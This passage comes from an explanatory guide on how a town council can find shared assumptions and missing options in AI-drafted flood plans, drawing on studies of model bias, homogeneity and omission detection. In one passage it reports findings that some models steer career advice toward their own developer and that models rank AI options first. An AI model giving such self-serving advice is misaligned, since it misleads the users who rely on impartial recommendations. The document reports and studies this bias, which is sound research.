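One tool picks out words in a requirement whose meaning seems unclear, such as "quickly". A language model then writes down the assumption behind each word, what could go wrong if it is false, and a question that would settle it. A human analyst confirms or edits the answers before the tool rewrites the requirement. The tool had an F1 score of 0.79 (precision 0.81, recall 0.78), compared with 0.46 for a search for vague keywords and 0.62 for a language model with a simple prompt.

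The reference data for that result contain 312 requirements and 847 assumptions, and it isn't clear whether people or a language model labelled them. The paper's introduction describes the labelling as manual, but a later section describes a program that used a language model to produce the labels. If a model did label them, the F1 score partly measures agreement between two models.

Neither tool has been shown to work on plans like the council's, and there is reason to expect worse results on them. An assumption in code usually shows up in particular lines, and HiddenLens is designed to find assumptions behind particular words. The plan to "raise the levee by one metre" assumes 30 years of upkeep, but no word in that phrase refers to upkeep. Singh and colleagues themselves note that nothing in a text marks an assumption that has been left out.

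Even the recall that these tools achieve on software would cause problems in step 3 of the procedure. Wu's two combined models found 82% of the assumptions by the looser standard. If a tool had an independent 82% chance of finding a shared assumption in each of the five flood plans, it would find that assumption in all five only 37% of the time (0.82⁵), but in at least one more than 99.9% of the time. The council should therefore run the negation test on the whole merged list, as in the table above. Testing only the assumptions found in every plan would probably leave most of the shared ones untested.

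This calculation is too optimistic because a tool that overlooks upkeep in the levee plan will probably overlook it in the other four plans too.

### Advice that stays the same when the situation changes

Some defaults are easier to see across many problems than within one set of plans. A 2026 study by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, described by Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, looked for them in business advice. The researchers told seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two opposed solutions to workplace problems. One choice was between long-term and short-term growth, and another was between using technology to replace workers and using it to support them.

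In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina writes that the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly across thousands of simulations, regardless of context. If the models had responded to the details of each case, their choices should have varied. In many cases, they kept favoring the same strategy even when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for the pros and cons.

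That is a serious problem for anyone who collects plans from several AI companies to get different starting points. But a constant answer isn't always a mistake, because if supporting workers really is the better choice for most firms, a good adviser would recommend it to most firms. The forced choice also excludes answers that combine both strategies, though ChatGPT sometimes gave them anyway. The study doesn't show how narrow a set of five drafted plans would be, since drafting plans is a different task from choosing between two strategies.

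Context does change the answers to some questions. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that models' answers about sustainability depended heavily on the kind of organization in the prompt. The models agreed most strongly that social responsibility is compatible with profit when the prompt described a close-knit, cooperative "clan" culture, and least strongly when it described a competitive "market" culture. A description of a company's culture may hint at the expected answer in a way that ordinary facts about a business don't, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

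The council can use the method by giving its AI system descriptions of invented towns. One might have 12 homes at risk and plenty of higher ground nearby, so that moving people is realistic. Another might have 4,000 homes in a narrow valley, where moving people would be very difficult. If the system's plans include barriers for both towns and never include moving the 12 households, the frame of the council's own plans is probably the model's default and has little to do with the council's town.

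This test works only for facts that the council thinks to vary. If every invented town has an upkeep budget, the council can't tell from the answers that the plans depend on one.

### When the checker shares the assumption

A model used to find the assumptions that plans share may make the same assumptions itself. For example, a model that treats the houses as fixed when it writes flood plans may do so again when it reviews them. The accuracy figures can't rule this out, because an assumption missing from both the tool's output and the reference list doesn't lower the score.

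AssumptionMiner shows how this can happen. GPT-4o wrote the reference list and also scored highest against it, at 0.884, while no other single model scored above 0.774. Wu flags the GPT-4o score for this reason and relies mainly on the other models. Two developers checked the assumptions for 30 of the tasks, but they only judged entries that GPT-4o had written. They removed two of the 111 and added none. Their check is good evidence that the listed assumptions are real, but it reveals little about how many are missing.

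Using a model from another company helps with only some biases. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested career advice for a user choosing between an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid offer from another, then swapped the companies. All the Anthropic models tested substantially favored their own company, OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini slightly disfavored its own company. A reviewer model from another developer might well catch such a bias.

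*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that language models repeatedly put AI at the top when asked to recommend options in several domains. A second model could easily approve such a recommendation because it would have made the same one. The council cannot know in advance which kind of bias affects its flood plans.

People can know things about the town that no model does. A maintenance worker may know that the pumps from the last scheme rusted in a shed, and a letting agent may know that half the riverside tenants want to leave. People who would lose from a plan also have a reason to look for its weak points. Skill at reframing is a weaker reason to use people, since the human writers in Choi and colleagues' study scored lower on it than the models did.

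Human reviewers share assumptions too. Five levee engineers could all take upkeep for granted because another department pays for it. The council will learn more from reviewers with different interests and jobs than from several with the same training. It could ask a tenant, an upstream farmer, an insurer, a budget officer and an engineer from a town that moved its homes. Each reviewer should list the assumptions they find before seeing the model's list, because otherwise they may only check what is already there.

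Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what everyone has missed. Ecologists count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for assumptions:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ (number on both lists)

If a model lists 12 assumptions, a reviewer lists 8, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 8 ÷ 6, or 16. The two lists contain 14 different assumptions, so about two are missing from both.

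The formula requires the lists to be independent, and shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the second list came from a similar model and all 8 of its assumptions were also on the first. The estimated total would be 12, which suggests that nothing is missing, even if both lists left out the assumption that the houses must stay where they are. The estimate is therefore more believable when the second list comes from someone who had no part in writing the plans and would be affected by them.

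## Options that every plan leaves out

Once the council notices that all five plans keep the houses where they are, a buyout is an obvious plan to add. Other omissions are less obvious. A warning system would work with or without a levee, so it is compatible with all five plans, but nothing in them suggests it. An omission is a valid option that no plan in the set contains, so finding one requires comparing the set with something outside it.

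Comparing the plans with a reference set can reveal missing options if someone has already written a good set. Estimates from repeated sampling can suggest that options are missing, but not which ones. The council could also compare its plans with those from an earlier version of the model, other models or people. Or it could ask a reviewer what is missing.

### What the model offered before post-training

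A base model is a language model that developers have not yet post-trained into an assistant. It continues text instead of following instructions, and its answers often ramble, but they show which options the model learned before post-training. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) used base models to find out which climate solutions become rarer after post-training.

The study covered 29 models. Twenty-four came from eight families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with each family represented by a small base model, its post-trained version and a larger post-trained model. The other five were ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and four fast models from major developers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Each model answered each of 64 differently worded requests 50 times, for a total of 92,800 completions. A typical request was for one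 sentence describing the best concrete solution to the climate crisis.

GPT-5-mini extracted the key terms from each answer. The researchers sorted 12,000 of these terms into 48 topics with the help of clustering software, and a program assigned the rest to the topic of the most similar terms. For each topic, a statistical model then separated the effect of post-training from differences between model families and prompts:

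log-odds of a mention = baseline + effect of model version + effect of model family + effect of prompt wording

They repeated the study on poverty and homelessness with 51,200 completions, this time comparing only the base models with the large post-trained ones.

| Problem | More common after post-training | Less common after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Renewable energy, energy efficiency | Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems, nuclear energy |
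| Poverty and homelessness | Universal basic income, reskilling | Landlord reform, pension reform |

Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy was about 44.7 times more likely to appear in a large post-trained model's answer than in a small base model's. That figure is a ratio of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of 11.2, or a probability of 92%, which is only 4.6 times as high. The comparison also mixes the effect of post-training with that of model size.

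The researchers argue that post-training favours technical fixes over political and social change. The climate results fit this claim well, but the homelessness results fit it less well, since a universal basic income is itself a large political change. The four fast models also mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older post-trained models did, so an option that one generation of models leaves out may return in the next.

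Part of the shift may come from the wording of the requests, since base models had to complete a sentence while post-trained models received an instruction. The word "concrete" in the requests also led one post-trained model to recommend "a reinforced concrete structure" as the best way to survive climate change. Asking for the single best solution in one sentence leaves little room for unusual options, so a topic that disappears from these answers might still appear in a list of five plans.

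That last problem also affects the test of brainstorming. The researchers had the four fast models list 15 ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then answer the original question in one sentence. The final sentences relied a little less on renewables and mentioned alternative economic systems a little more, but social and economic change remained rare, and clean transport became rarer. However, the researchers scored only the final sentences. In their example, the final sentence left out ideas from the list such as soil carbon farming and a ban on diesel fleets. A council would read the whole list, so brainstorming probably helps the council more than these results suggest.

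ClimateGPT stayed closest to the base models, though it also rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. The study tested only one specialised model, so this is mild evidence for trying one.

The council could try the same comparison with an open model. If buyouts appear in the base model's answers but never in the assistant's, the model learned about them in training, and a more specific request should get the assistant to suggest them. The comparison can't reveal an option that was missing from the training data, and it requires a base model, which developers of leading commercial models rarely release.

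### What people think of that models don't

People can suggest options that no version of a model would, but those options are useful only if they are any good. Models might leave out the strange options people suggest because most of those options are bad.

Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested this. They collected three kinds of human writing: college admissions essays, unusual uses for everyday objects, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. They had GPT-5-mini respond to the same prompts, then placed each human response among 120 AI responses and measured how far it was from what the AI tended to write.

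The score combines how isolated a response is from dense groups of similar responses with how poorly it fits into any single group. When people and models list uses for a brick, most answers involve building something or weighing something down. Grinding the brick up to make a dye is far from both groups, while playing "extreme Jenga" with bricks falls between them.

The table shows how nine outcomes changed as human responses moved further from the AI's. A value of 0.10 means that the outcome was 0.10 standard deviations higher when the distance was one standard deviation greater.

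| Task | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays | Creativity, scored by software | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Admissions essays | Author's SAT score | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Admissions essays | Author's college grades | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Unusual uses | Originality, rated by people | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Unusual uses | Originality, scored by software | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
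| Advice | Originality, rated by people | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Advice | Originality, scored by software | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Advice | Quality, rated by people | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Advice | Effectiveness, scored by software | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.11 |

None of the nine outcomes was meaningfully worse for responses far from the AI's. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything above −0.10 as no worse, and every interval lies above that threshold.

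The last two rows matter most to the council because they are about whether advice would work. Distant advice was about as good as the rest, with no sign that it was better. The other positive results are less useful here, because unusual advice would naturally seem more original, and an applicant's grades are weak evidence of whether an idea in their essay was good. The essays also came only from admitted students, so the sample leaves out unusual essays that failed.

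Human responses also covered a wider range than the AI's in all three tasks. I suggested earlier that gaps like this might exist partly because studies compare many people with one model. Moon and colleagues partly address this by comparing 240 people's uses for a brick with answers from 66 models. The human ideas still covered a wider range, and people rated those furthest from all 66 models as more original. For a fork, people working alone came up with a wider range of uses than people working with GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the result is still a reason for the council to collect residents' ideas before showing them the AI's plans.

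### Why adding models helps less than expected

Asking models from several companies for plans is easier than holding a public meeting, but it reveals missing options only if the models leave out different ones. If five models all omit buyouts, comparing their plans won't reveal that option.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found signs that different models give similar answers. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used embeddings to compare the answers. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and models from different companies used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. The researchers warn that combining models may not give real diversity if their training overlaps.

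The similarity figures are weaker evidence of convergence than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method, and 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what different ideas would produce. The original study still shows some convergence, because its answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

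Sorting answers by idea avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river. The share was 90.2% in answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so most requests would probably produce less agreement.

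Asking for more options at once may work better than adding models. In the same data, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 labeled comparisons appeared only in those answers. Collecting one metaphor from each of many models would have produced mostly river metaphors. The council has already asked for five options, but it could ask for 20.

### Asking a reviewer what is missing

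Research on simpler tasks suggests that a language model would be unreliable at identifying what the five plans leave out, although giving it the plans and asking would be the quickest check.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked which ones were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on software changes. Finding inserted lines was far easier. The three models tested on this scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on software changes.

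Fu and colleagues suspect that this happens because attention, the mechanism a model uses to look back at its input, picks out items that are there and so has nothing to pick out where one is missing. In support of this, marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models tested are now old, and a simple program can compare two versions of a document perfectly, so the test is mainly useful for showing where the difficulty lies.

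*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to the council's. Some doctors use AI tools that draft medical notes from recorded consultations, and developers use model judges to check the drafts. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy, and in the rest it was something added or altered. Each judge was also given the transcript of the consultation.

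The researchers tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether they checked for accuracy alone or for accuracy and completeness, gave a verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the flawed note below the sound one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.50. When the flaw was added or altered content, the versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94, but when it was an omission, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63.

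Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking whether the note contained each one, worked better. The table shows how often each of the four methods flagged notes with an omission, and how often it wrongly flagged sound ones.

| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
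| List the facts, grade their importance, check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes/no verdict has the highest detection rate, but it also flags a third of the sound notes. A council that asks "is anything missing?" may likewise get a confident yes even when the set has no serious gap.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. In one comparison, a judge that gave a single score got 0.57 on omissions. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.63. When the judge instead had to mark each fact as present or absent, the result was 0.79. The council should therefore ask a model about each option separately ("does any plan buy out homes?") rather than give it the list and ask for an overall opinion.

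Listing and checking still missed most omissions, and it did worst when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. The method that graded each fact's importance caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. A plan set could have the same problem. If the levee plan ended by saying that the town "may also wish to consider relocation in the long term", a checker could easily count buyouts as covered. An option should therefore count only if a plan would carry it out.

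The judges in the eight-version test had to answer without reasoning first. When one judge was allowed to reason, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its results on added or altered content also rose, so the difference remained. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. The doctors caught only a quarter to a third of either, so human review isn't a complete solution, but people may not share the models' particular weakness in spotting omissions.

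### No transcript lists the options

Checking a medical note has an advantage that checking plans doesn't, because the transcript contains everything that could be missing. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in consultations that people had scripted, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts the authors had written down. Nobody has a transcript of every way to deal with a flood. For plans, the result depends on both steps:

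chance of catching an omission = chance the option is on the list × chance the check notices that it's missing

If the list contains 60% of the missing options and the check is right 95% of the time, the council will find 57% of those options. A perfect check would raise this to only 60%, while a list with 90% of the options would raise it to 86%. With five plans to read, checking is easy, and most of the effort should go into the list.

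A model may write that list poorly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models list the members of a set with how well they judge one candidate at a time. In one test, a model was given 15 words and had to list those that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in the main series, had an F1 score of 0.48 when listing the words and 0.77 when judging them one by one.

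The researchers also planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the margin of error for omissions includes zero. To spot a missing answer, a reviewer has to think of it rather than just question one already on the page.

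Most of these models were small and answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between listing and judging almost disappeared on tasks with a simple rule. But reasoning did not help when the model had to write tests for a program from a description. That task is more like listing flood options, because no simple rule generates the answer.

Chen and colleagues also point out that omissions get worse when a review only removes plans. If the council's engineers meet just to strike out weak plans, they can only narrow the set, so their review should end with a chance to add a plan.

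### People overlook missing branches too

The council can't rely on its own sense of completeness either. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that wouldn't start. The branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition, the starting system, vandalism and finally "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

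With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned about 39%. The second group should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but assigned only 14%. They gave most of the missing share to the branches still shown. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

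A council that reads five plans and estimates how much they leave out is likely to make the same mistake. The experiments also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches. Three of the council's five plans are for barriers, so barriers may seem like a larger part of the solution than if they were listed as one approach with three versions.

These were judgments about broken cars, and estimating how often causes occur is different from thinking of plans. Still, the council can easily write its list of options before it reads the AI's plans, so that the plans don't shape its idea of a complete list.

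### Building the list

Starting from goals helps the council find options that the wording of the request doesn't suggest. "Deal with the flooding" suggests keeping water out. The council could instead list its goals, such as preventing injuries, limiting damage, getting people home quickly, and keeping the cost from ruining any household. It can then ask what it would do if each goal were the only one. To prevent injuries, it would probably start with warnings and evacuation, while to protect household finances it would think of insurance.

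Asking the people affected adds options that officials may not think of. The question should be what each person would do with the same budget, rather than what they think of the levee. A tenant might want guaranteed housing after a flood, an upstream farmer might offer to let a field flood in return for payment, and a shopkeeper might want a grant for waterproof doors.

A grid is more mechanical. The engineers' table of decision features described plans that already existed, but the council can also combine the features to find plans that don't. Suppose it uses three of them:

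- **Who acts:** the town, households or the national government
- **Instrument:** construction, equipment, purchase, rules, information or payments
- **When people must act:** years ahead, hours ahead, during the flood or afterwards

This gives 3 × 6 × 4, or 72 combinations, and the council's five plans fall into three of them. Many of the others are useless, such as buying houses during a flood. But combining households, construction and years ahead suggests raising the houses, and combining the town, information and hours ahead suggests a warning system. Going through all 72 at 45 seconds each takes under an hour.

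A program can do the same thing on a much larger scale. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, looked for research ideas that make sense but that nobody is likely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring elements, such as a training method or a kind of evaluation, and scored all 3,353,896 combinations of three. One model estimated how well a combination fits together (coherence), and another estimated how close it is to what existing groups of researchers work on (availability). The final score is:

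score = 0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unavailability

Both parts are on a common scale, and unavailability is high when no group of researchers is close to the idea. To test the method, the researchers built everything from papers published before 2025 and checked whether the scores picked out combinations that first appeared in 2025. When the method selected under 1% of the possible combinations, it found the new ones at 35.9 times the chance rate. It was much weaker where it would be most useful, on combinations the researchers class as strictly novel, with a best rate of only 3.24 times chance.

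The program lists every combination and a model only judges them, so nobody has to remember the options. This avoids the weakness that Chen and colleagues found. But a grid can't contain a feature or a value that its author left out. If "who acts" includes only the town, no combination will give a plan for households to carry out.

Doing nothing belongs on every list because it shows whether the other plans are worth their cost. Suppose floods cause a town an average of $300,000 in damage a year. A levee that prevents 80% of the damage would save $240,000 a year but cost $400,000 a year to build and maintain, so on money alone the town would be better off without it. A council that compares the levee only with four more expensive plans might not notice this.

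### The list applied to the flood plans

Together, these methods might give the council eight options that its five plans leave out. The town, the reasons and the decisions are all invented.

| Option | How the council found it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Buy out riverside homes | Goal: no one hurt | Add |
| Set up a warning system | Grid: town, information, hours ahead | Add |
| Subsidise flood insurance | Goal: no household ruined | Ask insurers for a price |
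| Guarantee housing after a flood | A tenant | Ask the tenants' group for details |
| Ban new building by the river | Grid: town, rules, years ahead | Combine with any plan |
| Raise the houses | Grid: households, construction, years ahead | Leave out: most share walls and can't be raised separately |
| Widen the river channel | An engineer from another town | Leave out: the town would have to replace its only bridge |
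| Do nothing | On every list | Keep for comparison |

With barriers, storage and removal, the full list has 11 options. The AI's plans covered three of them, or 27%. The council has given reasons for leaving out two options, and without those the plans covered three of nine, or 33%. The council should report both figures, because anyone who disagrees about the bridge will want the first.

The council can offer a wider choice without adding more plans. If it replaces the flood wall and the temporary barriers with the buyout and the warning system, it will still have five plans, but they will take five approaches instead of three. Because the temporary barriers are the cheapest barrier option, the council might prefer to keep them and drop the levee instead.

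The council could use a model to help with the checking, giving it each of the 11 options separately and asking which plan, if any, would carry out that option and which sentence shows this. A person can then read the sentence in a few seconds and catch plans that only mention the option in passing.

### Good reasons to leave an option out

A set that contained every option would be too long to use, and some omissions improve the set. Fox and colleagues found that good medical notes also leave out minor facts. When they extended their check from critical facts to less important ones, it flagged 59% of the notes with an omission but also 36% of the sound ones. If a checker treats every omission as a fault, the important ones will be hard to find. Peter and colleagues accept that some of what post-training removes is harmful and should stay out, though they note that someone has to decide what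 counts as harmful.

The clearest reason for the council to leave out an option is that it fails a test of what would work that the council set before seeing the options. Another is that a plan already in the set does at least as well for everyone affected. Doing better on average isn't enough, because a levee may reduce average damage more than a buyout would and still be worse for a family that wants to leave.

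Lack of power is a weaker reason for leaving out an option than it seems. The town can't change national insurance rules, but it can ask the government to change them, or it can pay part of the premium itself. Unpopularity is an even weaker reason if nobody has asked the people affected. Officials might drop the buyout because they assume residents would hate it, when half the tenants already want to move.

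Whatever the reason, the council should write it down next to the option, along with what would change its mind. If engineers find in ten years that the bridge needs replacing anyway, the main objection to widening the channel will be gone, and somebody will need to know that widening was ruled out because of the bridge.
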